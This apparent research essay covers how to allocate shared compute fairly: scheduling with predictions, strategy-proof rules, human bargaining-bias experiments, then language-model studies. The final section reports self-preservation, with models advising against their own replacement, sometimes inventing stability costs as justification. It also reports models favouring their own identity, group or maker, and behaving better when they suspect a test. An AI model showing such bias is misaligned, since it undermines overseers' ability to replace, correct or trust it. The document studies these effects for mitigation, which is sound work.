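For example, suppose *R* is 3 and there are ten jobs. Running only the first job for an hour adds ten hours to the total, one for each unfinished job. If that job finishes at the end of the hour and the other nine need only seconds, the best total would have been about one hour. Ten hours is well over the limit of three times that, so the scheduler has to share the machine from the start. Once three or fewer jobs are left, it can safely run them in the predicted order. Preferential round-robin hedges at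 the same rate throughout, even when wrong predictions could do little harm. With the worst case capped at 3 times the best total, it guarantees only a factor of 2 when the predictions are perfect, which is no better than plain round-robin, while Benomar and Perchet's rule guarantees about 1.16.

Their rule uses only the predicted order of the jobs, not the predicted lengths, and they prove that knowing the lengths as well wouldn't improve the trade-off. So a designer who shows a deterministic scheduler a ranking, and hides the sizes behind it, loses nothing by this measure. For a coordinator with a masked role, a ranking also has the advantage of giving it less to recognise its own job by than an exact number of hours. (Rules that make random choices can beat the deterministic trade-off if they have predicted lengths. Whether they can do it with the order alone is an open question.)

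In simulations with 100 jobs and *R* at 3, the new rule's total was 3% to 9% above the best when the predictions were accurate. It did worse than more cautious rules when job lengths were heavy-tailed and prediction errors were very large, because it follows a misleading order for longer.

*Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2026) independently reached nearly the same trade-off and also gives results for each specific number of jobs. The basic version of its method returns to round-robin at the first wrong prediction. Real predictions are always slightly off, and in Benomar and Perchet's simulations this version did no better than round-robin when the predictions contained any noise. The paper also describes a version that tolerates small errors but has a slightly weaker guarantee against large ones.

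One can also disclose the exact lengths of only some jobs, as in *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling with Partial Predictions* (2024). That paper's method runs the known jobs shortest first while sharing the machine between them and the unknown jobs. Two known jobs then cause each other no unnecessary waiting, while two unknown jobs cause each other as much as under round-robin. A known and an unknown job cause unnecessary waiting mainly when the unknown one is longer. With many jobs, disclosing a random half of the lengths therefore removes about half of round-robin's unnecessary waiting.

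*Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Progress Bars* (2025) considers information that arrives while a job is running. If every job reliably reveals its length once it is a quarter done, the scheduler can use round-robin for the first quarter of each job and then finish the job without interruption. Round-robin at most doubles the best possible total completion time, so the first quarters add at most 0.5 of that total. The remaining three quarters add at most 0.75, so the whole schedule is within a factor of 1.25 of the best. A training run that logs its progress would suit this method better than a search that might end at any moment.

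### When claimants report their own needs

If the job's owner supplies the estimate, the owner may lie. Under shortest-job-first, the owner of the 10-hour job can claim that it takes half an hour. That job then finishes an hour sooner, and the other user's job finishes ten hours later. The guarantees against bad predictions cover lies as well as mistakes, so they limit the damage, but the owner still has a reason to lie.

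Users are tempted to exaggerate when larger claims bring larger shares. In *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026) describe a university computing cluster shared by several labs. The university could ask each lab to rate its jobs from 1 to 10 and run the highest-rated ones. But a 7 may not mean the same to every lab, and a lab could rate all its jobs 10.

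Padding may also be innocent. If the cluster kills any job that overruns its requested time, a careful user will ask for more time than the job should need. Whether or not the padding is innocent, the scheduler can avoid relying on requests by estimating needs from past use, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as one source of predictions. But this doesn't work for a new kind of job, and a claimant that knows its past use determines its next allocation has a reason to keep its jobs running longer than necessary.

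The alternative is to choose a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose the coordinator's job can use 40 GPU-hours, the other agent's can use 80, and a neutral scheduler has 100 to divide. If it divides them in proportion to the requests, an honest coordinator gets 33 hours, but one that asks for about 53 gets the 40 it needs. The other agent has the same incentive to exaggerate, so the requests soon reveal little about how much compute either job can use.

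Now suppose the scheduler guarantees each claimant up to 50 hours and gives the other claimant any of those hours that go unrequested. The coordinator asks for 40 and gets 40, and the other agent gets 60. If the coordinator asked for more, it would get hours it can't use, and if it asked for less, it would fall short. The other agent still wants 80, but it would get 60 even if it asked for 100. Each claimant does best by telling the truth, whatever the other says. Economists call such a rule *strategy-proof*.

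This rule works only if there is a limit to how much compute each claimant can use. If both could always use more, both would truthfully ask for everything and the scheduler would split the hours evenly again. Because the rule is strategy-proof, a claimant gains nothing by lying about what it wants, but it may still want more than it should get. A coordinator that should get 30 hours but prefers 40, like the one with a bias of 10 hours in the earlier model, would honestly ask for 40 and receive them.

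Charging for the resource is another way to discourage inflated claims. Lin and colleagues mention that Google has an internal marketplace that uses changing prices to allocate shared resources for training models. Their own proposal is for organisations that don't want to charge. If there are *n* labs, a job counts as high-value when it is in the top 1/*n* of its own lab's jobs, so a lab doesn't have to say how its jobs compare with anyone else's. In each period, every lab reports how many high-value jobs it has waiting, and the cluster picks at random among the labs that report at least one.

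A lab could still report a high-value job in every period. So the cluster keeps a running estimate, for each pair of labs, of how much each lab's reports have reduced the other's chances of being served. If the harm to another lab exceeds a limit, the lab that caused it has to report zero for a while. An honest lab's reports do no harm on average, so it rarely reaches the limit.

Lin and colleagues prove a guarantee for an honest lab that holds even if all the other labs collude against it. The benchmark is the value the lab would get if the cluster immediately ran the lab's best jobs, up to an equal share of the capacity. Over a long period, an honest lab gets nearly the largest fraction of this benchmark that a fully informed planner could promise to every lab. They don't claim that honesty is always a lab's best strategy.

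That fraction can be well below 1. Suppose two labs each have a valuable job in half of all periods, and a job is worthless unless it runs immediately. In a quarter of the periods neither lab has a valuable job, so even the planner can promise each lab only 75% of its benchmark. With many labs the figure falls to about 63%. If jobs can wait a long time, it approaches 100%.

### Language-model agents as claimants

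Language models may not respond to these incentives as the theory assumes. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested language models on matching rules, which use ranked preferences to assign people to places, such as pupils to schools.

Some of these rules reward misreporting. Under the Boston rule, once used for the city's public schools, every school first fills its places from the pupils who ranked it first, and these admissions are final. A pupil who narrowly misses a popular first choice may find that the second choice is already full, so a pupil can sometimes do better by listing a less popular school first. Under deferred acceptance, admissions stay provisional until the end, and a school can replace an admitted pupil with one who has higher priority. Trying for the popular school first doesn't hurt a pupil's chances at the others,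 so the rule is strategy-proof for the pupils.

In each trial, five agents applied for places offered by five others. Hoshino and colleagues tested five matching rules and two forms of free negotiation, with the agents cast as job seekers and companies, pupils and high schools, or parents and nurseries. They used five sets of preferences and ran 100 trials of each combination. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a profitable lie.

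The matching rules generally produced more stable and more efficient results than free negotiation. The agents also told the truth substantially more often than people did in comparable experiments. In the human experiment that Hoshino and colleagues use as their main comparison, only 45% to 55% of participants reported their true preferences under deferred acceptance, even though lying couldn't help them.

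But strategy-proofness didn't reliably predict how truthful the models were. One rule, a modified form of deferred acceptance, improves applicants' results by setting aside some priorities that block better assignments. It is not strategy-proof, yet 65% to 70% of the human participants told the truth under it. Hoshino and colleagues predicted that language models would see that they could manipulate it and be less honest than people, but the models were more honest. Another rule, top trading cycles, lets applicants exchange their priorities and is strategy-proof, but it didn't always produce more truth-telling than the modified rule.

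The models may have been honest without working out that honesty was their best strategy. A model that copies out the preferences in its prompt would also look truthful, and might stop reporting them truthfully if its user told it to get the best place by any means. The experimenters had also given the agents the preferences they reported, so the results show how models act as claimants for someone else, not whether a model would favour its own work if it were the allocator.

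*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied a rule in which a larger claim costs more. Each agent bids for a shared resource, pays its bid, and receives a share proportional to that bid. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and bid only in their own interest, they both end up bidding 0.5. Each gets half, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5 after paying. If they both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half, but the net gain is 0.9.

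Yao and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro and ran each agent in a separate session, so neither could see the other's reasoning. When the agents were prompted to maximise only their current-round profit, their bids converged on the selfish level. When they were prompted to maximise their total profit over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

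A third prompt contained an explanation that both sides would gain by lowering their bids together, along with suggestions to bid low as a signal and to punish an opponent who took advantage. With this prompt, the two agents cooperated and settled near the outcome with the highest combined profit in three successive trials of ten rounds each, although the prompt had supplied most of the strategy.

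This kind of cooperation isn't necessarily harmful to a designer who wants the bids to reveal needs, because the shares don't change if every agent lowers its bid by the same factor. But selfish bidding can distort the shares when agents value the resource differently, though a known theorem limits the loss to a quarter of the best achievable value.

In games with more agents, the agents approached the best joint outcome when they could see every individual bid, but not when they saw only the total. When an agent didn't know how much the others valued the resource, it tended to assume in its written reasoning that their valuations matched its own. A coordinator that can't see the other job's needs might make a similar assumption and plan for a training run as if it were another batch of simulations.

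## Experiments with people who learn their role late or not at all

Unlike scheduling research, which isolates the loss from missing information, experiments with people mostly measure bias. They compare what people judge to be fair when they know which side they are on and when they don't.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early experiment by Messick and Sentis that was in effect a role-swap test. Participants heard that one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours, then said how much the second person should be paid. Those cast as the 10-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those cast as the 7-hour worker said $30.29. Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71 and equal pay would be $25, so the first group came close to proportionality and the second group's average was about halfway between the two rules.

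### The motorcycle case

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether it matters when people learn their role. Landeo (2014) describes the experiment in detail in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*. Students of law and public policy bargained in pairs over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claims $100,000 from a car driver after an accident. Both read the same file from a real Texas case, with witness testimony, police reports and maps, and each knew the other had read it. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment.

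If they failed, a judge's award applied. The experimenters had shown the file to a judge in Texas, who set the award at $30,560, and they kept this figure secret until the end of the session. They didn't use the award from the original trial because students might have suspected them of picking a case with an unusually high or low award.

Before bargaining, each student stated what settlement would be fair and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The other side never saw these answers, so plaintiffs had no tactical reason to inflate them, and inflating the guess could cost them the bonus.

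Every five minutes, the two sides submitted offers at the same time. If the offers overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint, and if not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the bargaining continued. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) gives the stakes in real money. The defendant started with $10, and $10,000 in the case was worth $1. If a pair settled immediately on the judge's figure, the plaintiff would leave with $3.06 and the defendant with $6.94. If they never settled, each would lose $2.50 of that to fees, leaving them with $0.56 and $4.44, a combined $5 of the original $10.

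Some students learned their role before they read the file. Others learned it just before bargaining, after they had read the file and answered both questions. Landeo reports that pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle and took longer to do so. Plaintiffs who knew their role while reading also gave higher figures than defendants for both a fair settlement and the judge's award.

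In earlier experiments, the same researchers found that pairs with more biased judgements settled less often. But the bias may not have caused this, since stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. Randomly assigning when people learn their role addresses this problem, because stubborn people should be about equally common in both groups.

### Why the timing matters

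Both groups knew their roles when they bargained, so they had the same financial reason to press for a good deal. But one group already knew which side they were on when they read the evidence. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the experiment was that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. A student who knows she is the motorcyclist may dwell on whatever makes the driver look careless and skim the rest. If she learns her role an hour later, she has already read both sides' evidence with some care.

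The students' ratings of the evidence fit this account. After bargaining, they rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. Plaintiffs and defendants disagreed more in these ratings if they had known their roles while reading, though hostile bargaining could also have influenced the ratings. Autor also notes that learning the role early or late no longer seems to affect settlement once one controls for differences in the two sides' perceptions.

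It is less clear when in reading the bias arises. People might fail to take in the evidence against them, or take it in and then discount it. Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, pointed out that earlier experiments couldn't establish how much of the bias came from what people absorb from the background material (selective encoding). Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information. People who don't yet know their role have no reason to favour themselves at either stage.

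Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators' views of a fair outcome favoured their own side more strongly when they had more background information. The model of the GPU-hours case treated the bias as a fixed number of hours, however much the coordinator knew about the jobs. If the coordinator responds as these negotiators did, a longer file might increase the bias as well as improve the estimate.

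The 1995 experiment can't separate two possible causes of its result, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the design. Students in the late-role group read the file neutrally, but they also wrote down two neutral figures, and committing to those figures may have helped them stay impartial. The result does suggest that some of the benefit survives even if people learn their role before they decide, whereas delayed disclosure for an AI agent would keep the role hidden until the split was final.

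### A replication with a smaller effect

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when people knew their role before studying the case, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original.

Hippel and Hoeppner also ran a Bayesian replication analysis, which weighs how credible competing models are given the new data. It assigned most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They argue that this happened because the effect they observed was much smaller than the original. If the true effect is small, a model that predicts no effect can fit better than one that predicts a large effect. They consider the replication successful, which is fair for the direction of the effect, but it would be unwise to expect an effect of the original size elsewhere.

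The setting may explain part of the difference. The original pairs talked face to face, and Hippel and Hoeppner describe their own laboratory as highly controlled. Arguing in person gives people more chances to annoy each other, and annoyance could turn a modest disagreement about the evidence into a failed negotiation.

The replication also supports the original explanation. Hippel and Hoeppner estimated how much of the effect on settlement each measure of bias explained, and found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of it. This estimate is weaker evidence than the random assignment of roles, because the experimenters didn't control how people weighed the arguments.

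### Removing the bias without hiding the role

If bias comes from neglecting the other side's evidence, making people look at that evidence might reduce the bias while letting them keep their role. A warning doesn't seem to be enough. Babcock and colleagues report that telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. People who had heard about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

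A classroom exercise with law students gave a similar result. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used data from 391 students who held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Each student was randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a justice. Afterwards, they predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. More than half of the government's advocates predicted a government victory, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's advocates, and the justices were in between. In most of the classes, students had known their roles for only about 40 minutes.

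In two semesters, a random half of the students saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect. These students had no stake in their prediction, so arguing for a side was apparently enough to produce the bias. The same could happen to a coordinator that has spent all day working for one user.

Babcock and colleagues tried a more demanding intervention with 49 pairs of business students, who bargained over the motorcycle case for points towards their course grade. All the students knew their role before reading about the case. In 23 of the pairs, each student then read a note explaining that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and so get a worse ruling than they expect. They were asked to think carefully about those weaknesses and write them down, but didn't have to show the list to anyone.

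| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average five-minute periods to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

That is 9 failures in 26 pairs, compared with 1 in 23. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The note warned students about unfavourable rulings and also required them to write the list. Warnings alone had failed before, so the list probably accounts for most of the effect.

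The gap between the guesses helps explain why some pairs failed to settle. Across both groups, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. Landeo describes a model by the legal economist Steven Shavell in which a case goes to trial if the amount the plaintiff expects to win exceeds the amount the defendant expects to lose by at least their combined legal costs. A pair saves $50,000 in combined fees by settling in the first five minutes, but only $40,000 by settling in the next five. If both members of a pair with a $41,800 gap trusted their own guesses and cared only about their payoffs, they could therefore settle only in the first five minutes.

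For human disputes, the list is more practical than hiding the role. As Babcock and colleagues point out, people in a road accident know from the outset whether they are the victim. A court can't make them forget this, but it can ask them to write down the weak points of their case. The designer of an AI agent can either hide the role or ask for the list. With the list, the agent keeps all its information, so it loses no capability from missing information, though we can't assume that a language model would respond to the exercise as business students did.

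### Why more settlements need not mean better decisions

These experiments provide little evidence about capability cost. Every student had the whole file when bargaining began. The experimenters withheld only the student's role, which has no bearing on what a judge who had read the same file would award. Withholding it could therefore hardly hurt performance on the measures they used.

Withholding people's roles might still have done harm that the experiments didn't measure. A plaintiff who reads the file without knowing her side may miss an argument she would have looked for, and then accept too little. Any dollar she gives up goes to the defendant, so the total paid out to the pair would be the same. The gap between the two sides' guesses can also hide errors. If both sides put the award at $60,000, the gap is zero even though both are nearly $30,000 too high.

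The opposite experiment would tell both sides their roles but withhold some of the evidence. Theory suggests that this can make negotiations fail even when neither side is biased. Landeo describes a model by Lucian Bebchuk in which the defendant knows how strong the plaintiff's case is but the plaintiff does not.

Suppose a claim for $100,000 has either a 20% or an 80% chance of success, with both equally likely, and a trial costs each side $10,000. The plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. The defendant knows the odds and will pay up to $30,000 to avoid a trial if the claim is weak, or up to $90,000 if it is strong. If the plaintiff also knew, she would demand that maximum and every case would settle. If she doesn't know, she can demand $30,000 and always get it, or demand $90,000 and get it half the time. When the higher demand fails, she takes a weak claim to trial and nets $10,000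 on average, so the higher demand is worth $50,000 on average. She therefore demands $90,000, and half the cases go to trial. The motorcycle experiments ruled out this problem by giving both sides the same file.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

Hiding people's positions from them also changes what they choose when there is no opponent to bargain with. In a 2023 study by Weidinger and colleagues, people chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow in helping a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group were more inclined than those who did to have the assistant give priority to the worst-off.

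This experiment is close to Rawls's thought experiment. It shows that knowing one's position influences the choice of principle, but not that the principle people chose without that knowledge is the right one. A person who might turn out to be the worst-off member also has a selfish reason to want protection for that member, so the choice need not reflect a greater concern for fairness.

### When people prefer not to know

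Ignorance of other people's stakes can have the opposite effect. Suppose the coordinator can take either 50 or 60 of the GPU-hours and knows that its own simulations would benefit from 60. It doesn't know whether taking the extra 10 would make the other agent's training run fail, but it could find out just by opening a log file. If it would feel obliged to take only 50 once it knew the run would fail, it has a reason not to open the file.

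In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, people who could avoid learning how their decision affected another person often did so, and they acted more selfishly than people who were told the facts. Economists call this "moral wiggle room" because not knowing lets people believe they have done nothing wrong.

In the GPU-hours model, hiding only the needs was the worst option even assuming that the coordinator's bias stays the same when it can't see them. If the coordinator instead takes 10 extra hours when it can see the harm and 20 when it can't, hiding the needs raises the loss from 100 to 800 rather than to 500. Letting a self-interested allocator decide which facts to look up carries the same risk, even if every fact is available.

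Researchers don't yet know whether language models avoid information in this way. People may do it to keep seeing themselves as fair, and a model may have no such self-image. Hua (2026) registered a trial, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, to test this. A model chooses between allocations, either with all the payoffs visible or with the other party's payoff hidden unless the model chooses to reveal it, which is free. The trial compares a plain prompt with prompts that tell the model to reason by different criteria, using 40 to 80 runs for each combination. Human participants judge how acceptable the choices are. An amendment in March 2026 added people who face the same choices themselves, including versions in which fairness costs more or selfishness does more harm.

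Some prompts also include a "self/self" condition, in which both payoffs presumably go to the decision-maker. This would be a useful check, because a model that skips free information even about its own payoffs is probably just careless. As of its April 2026 update, the registry listed the trial as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026 and no results.

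## Experiments on language models: how much self-favouring disappears when identity is hidden

Messick and Sentis had to compare different people because someone who has judged a case from one side can't judge it afresh from the other. An experimenter can give a language model the same case in both roles, using separate sessions. The model has no memory of the first session in the second, so a consistent difference between its answers must come from the role.

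### One upgrade, two roles

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) applies this role-swap test to a decision about the model's own future. It uses 1,000 generated scenarios in which a company considers replacing its AI system. Each scenario gives scores on three to five standard benchmarks for the deployed system and a candidate replacement. The candidate scores better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. The model answers once as the deployed system and once as the candidate, with the same scores both times. This is a kind of allocation, since one position goes to one of two claimants, but the model only gives advice and nobody acts on it.

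A model that recommends the upgrade in both roles is consistent. So is one that advises against it in both, because half a point may not be worth the trouble of switching. A self-favouring model keeps the deployed system when it is that system and replaces it when it is the candidate. Migliarini and colleagues call the frequency of this pattern the Self-Preservation Rate (SPR):

SPR = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*D* = keep and *C* = replace]

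*N* is the number of scenarios, and *D* and *C* are the model's answers as the deployed system and as the candidate. The bracket equals 1 for a scenario where both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Of the 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast had the highest, at 77.7%. General ability did not predict the rate well. Mistral Nemo scored 35% on a test of graduate-level science questions and Grok scored 86%, but their rates were nearly the same. A designer also cannot rely on results for an earlier version of a product, since GPT-5.1-Chat had a rate of 20.3% and GPT-5.2-Chat had 61.3%.

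More reasoning before the answer reduced the rate. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at the low reasoning setting to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. With Qwen3-8B, it fell from 85.6% with reasoning off to 41.6% with it on. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test, and this suspicion may have lowered their rates. Migliarini and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B by altering the internal activity that tracks whether the model thinks it is in a test. Suppressing that activity hardly changed the rate (56.7% to 56.2%), so suspicion wasn't lowering the measured rate in this model. Strengthening the activity cut the rate to 39.9%, so a model that suspects a test may behave better.

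Self-favouring was most common in the roughly half of scenarios where the two systems differed by less than 2 points. One model wrote in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four measures, then decided to argue for keeping the old one by raising stability and integration costs, neither of which the prompt had mentioned. Such arguments are hard to refute when the gap is small, though a wrong choice then also does little harm. But the bias also persisted in a version of the test where the deployed system was more likely to write malicious or vulnerable code. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate was 78.4% in that version, compared with 76.6% in the main test, although gpt-oss-20b's fell from 54.7% to 36.8%.

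To find out which role distorted the answers, Migliarini and colleagues also asked some of the models to act as neutral arbiters, comparing two outside systems with the same scores. As the candidate, Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its own neutral verdict in about 86% of scenarios, but as the deployed system it agreed in only 32%. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 81% and 51%. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from models rejecting replacement when they were the deployed system. In the closest cases, however, gpt-oss-20b mostly chose to keep the old system even as a neutral arbiter, and the inconsistency came mainly from it favouring itself as the candidate.

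The neutral arbiter has no stake in the allocation it makes, so this comparison is closer to recusal than to role masking. Migliarini and colleagues did not test a model that knew it was one of the two systems but not which one. Their results show how much bias a perfect mask would have to remove, but only other experiments can show how much masking removes in practice.

### What random answers would score

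If a model flipped a coin in each role, it would keep itself and then promote itself in 25% of scenarios. Llama-3.3-70B, with a rate of 28.5%, could therefore be mildly self-favouring or mostly erratic. The way to tell is to count the opposite reversal as well, in which the model recommends replacement when it is the deployed system and retention when it is the candidate. Coin flips would produce that 25% of the time too. Migliarini and colleagues give both figures for six models:

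| Model | Same answer in both roles | Favours itself twice | Favours the other twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 23.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | +77.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 23.3% | 76.6% | 0.1% | +76.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 23.3% | 75.9% | 0.8% | +75.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.3% | 54.8% | 0.9% | +53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.8% | 33.2% | 1.0% | +32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.6% | 3.7% | 23.7% | −20.0 |

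The last column is how much more often the model picks the new system when the model itself is the new system. Random answers add equally to both kinds of reversal, so they cancel out in the difference. For the first five models, the opposite reversal is so rare that random answers can't explain the result.

Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 90% of scenarios when the upgrade would replace it, and in 70% when it was the candidate. It therefore favoured the other model over itself, although a rate near zero had made it look indifferent to its role. (A regression by Migliarini and colleagues found no significant overall effect of role for Sonnet, but did find an effect that varied with the size of the gap.) In a further test with real product names and published scores, Sonnet accepted replacement by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. Like the legislators Roger Sherman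 worried about, it has a negative *b*, and masking its role would remove that error too.

The wording of the prompt accounts for some of the bias. Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct to put the company's utility before its personal interests cut its rate from 76.6% to 48.3%. A direct instruction to accept replacement cut it to 32.1%, and to 3.2% in the reasoning version of the model. Perhaps a model told "you are the deployed system" takes this partly as a request to argue for that system. For the designer of an allocator, the reason matters less than the fact that a role in the prompt can produce this bias.

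### Changing who the model thinks it is

If self-favouring depends on which option a model believes is its own, changing that belief should change the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested this on eight models, starting with a word game. A model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write one of two model names after each. An unbiased model would choose the name that favours itself half the time.

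On its public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 90% of its answers and over Gemini in 98%. Through the developer interface, the figures were 51% and 53%. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, while the developer interface leaves this out. They added one line identifying it as ChatGPT, and the preference returned, at 91% and 94%. When the line instead identified GPT-4o as Claude or Gemini, it favoured GPT less than 1% of the time. The effect also occurred with Kingo, a model they had invented.

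So a false identity moved the bias to a rival without reducing it. A designer who misled the GPU coordinator about which job was the coordinator's own would only be choosing which job got the extra hours. Leaving the identity out worked better, but it didn't make the models impartial. In another version of the game, which replaced the model names with words such as "me" and "them", the models linked themselves with the pleasant words even when they hadn't been told who they were. They still favoured themselves, but without an identity they couldn't apply that bias to a particular name, which is all role masking has to prevent.

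Lehr and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job applicants who had praised one model or another, and products built on those models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model gave the higher rating to the applicant or product associated with its assigned identity. The differences were mostly under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.74 to a security product that ran on GPT and 5.62 to the same product running on Gemini. When it was told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.60 and 5.88. One comparison went the other way. Gemini, correctly informed of its identity, rated a medical chatbot as safer when it ran on Claude.

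Asking the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed their ratings, which favoured their own side 65.6% of the time without the instruction and 64.9% with it. The students who bargained over the motorcycle case didn't respond to a warning either. These are all judgements about options, and the models had nothing to divide.

### When the label marks a group or a maker

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) studied how agents actually allocate points. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names play ten rounds of a point-sharing game. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version the agent gets nothing whatever it decides, as in earlier experiments on group bias in language models, while in the other it can keep points for itself.

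When agents could not keep points for themselves, the group label alone was often enough to produce a large bias, even with no record of earlier rounds. Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives its own group's member minus the points it gives the other group's. Showing the label raised this difference by 6.2 points in GPT-4.1 mini, but by only 1.8 when the model could keep points. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a large effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unevenly. Still, a bias measured when the agent can't keep anything probably overstates the label's effect on a real division of GPU-hours.

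The record of earlier rounds mattered more than the label when giving required a sacrifice. The record added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real record with scripted ones. The agents showed little or no favouritism after reading that everybody had split points evenly, and all 15 models favoured the other group after reading that their own group had done so. GPT-6 Astra, which almost always split the points 5–5 in live games, favoured its own group by 5.6 points after a script in which each group had favoured itself, and the other group by 6.7 points after the opposite script. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points after the self-favouring script but the other group by 3.2 points after the opposite one.

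So an allocator that looks fair in a short test may behave differently after working for a long time among agents that favour their own side. Chen's experiment hid the group of the other claimants, but the agents always knew which points they were keeping, so the experiment doesn't show what an allocator would do if it couldn't recognise its own share.

A model's advice can also favour the company that made it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

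In another test, a user with an interesting job and a duller but better-paid offer asked for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Most models mentioned a possible bias in their answers or reasoning summaries in under 1% of cases, but Fable did so in more than half of the cases where Anthropic made the offer. A designer who relies on a model's explanations to detect self-favouring could therefore miss much of it.

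Betley and colleagues also had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models at random, so an unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled as an older Claude model's 37% of the time and the one labelled as GPT-4o's 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Both agents also favoured the labels of more capable models.

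Telling the agents to open only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Neither agent was biased when the instruction named the question and answer columns as the ones to open. It seems safer to tell an agent exactly what to leave unread, or to delete the column, than to let it decide what fairness requires. Hiding the labels took away no useful information here because they were random, but genuine labels would have given a grader a clue about which answers were likely to be good.

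### Anonymous debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the result. The usual prompt marks which answer is the agent's own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed those markers, so that each agent saw the answers labelled only "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2". This is a simple form of role masking, although the agents were judging answers rather than allocating anything.

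Choi and colleagues looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed. They measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it stuck to its own (obstinacy). In their model of the debate, an agent has some belief α in each answer, and reading an answer adds a weight *w* to it. The probability of giving an answer is its share of the total, so

conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_own) + (*w*_peer − *w*_own)] / total.

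The first difference reflects the agent's prior assessment of the two answers, and averages out to zero if the agents are copies of the same model. The second is the identity bias, which is zero when the agent can't tell the answers apart, because the agent then has to weigh them equally.

With identity markers in place, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on a set of medical questions and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 61 percentage points. Without the markers, the gap was 2 points. But the bias Choi and colleagues removed was mostly deference to peers. The markers made agents side with their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Only Mistral-7B favoured its own answers, on two of the four tests.

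Hiding identity didn't always remove the bias. On the same medical questions, it moved Llama-8B from a gap of 15 points towards its peer to one of 16 points towards itself. The model of the debate predicts a gap near zero for identical agents without identity markers, so something other than the markers caused this one. Perhaps the agent recognised its own reasoning, or favoured whichever opinion came first.

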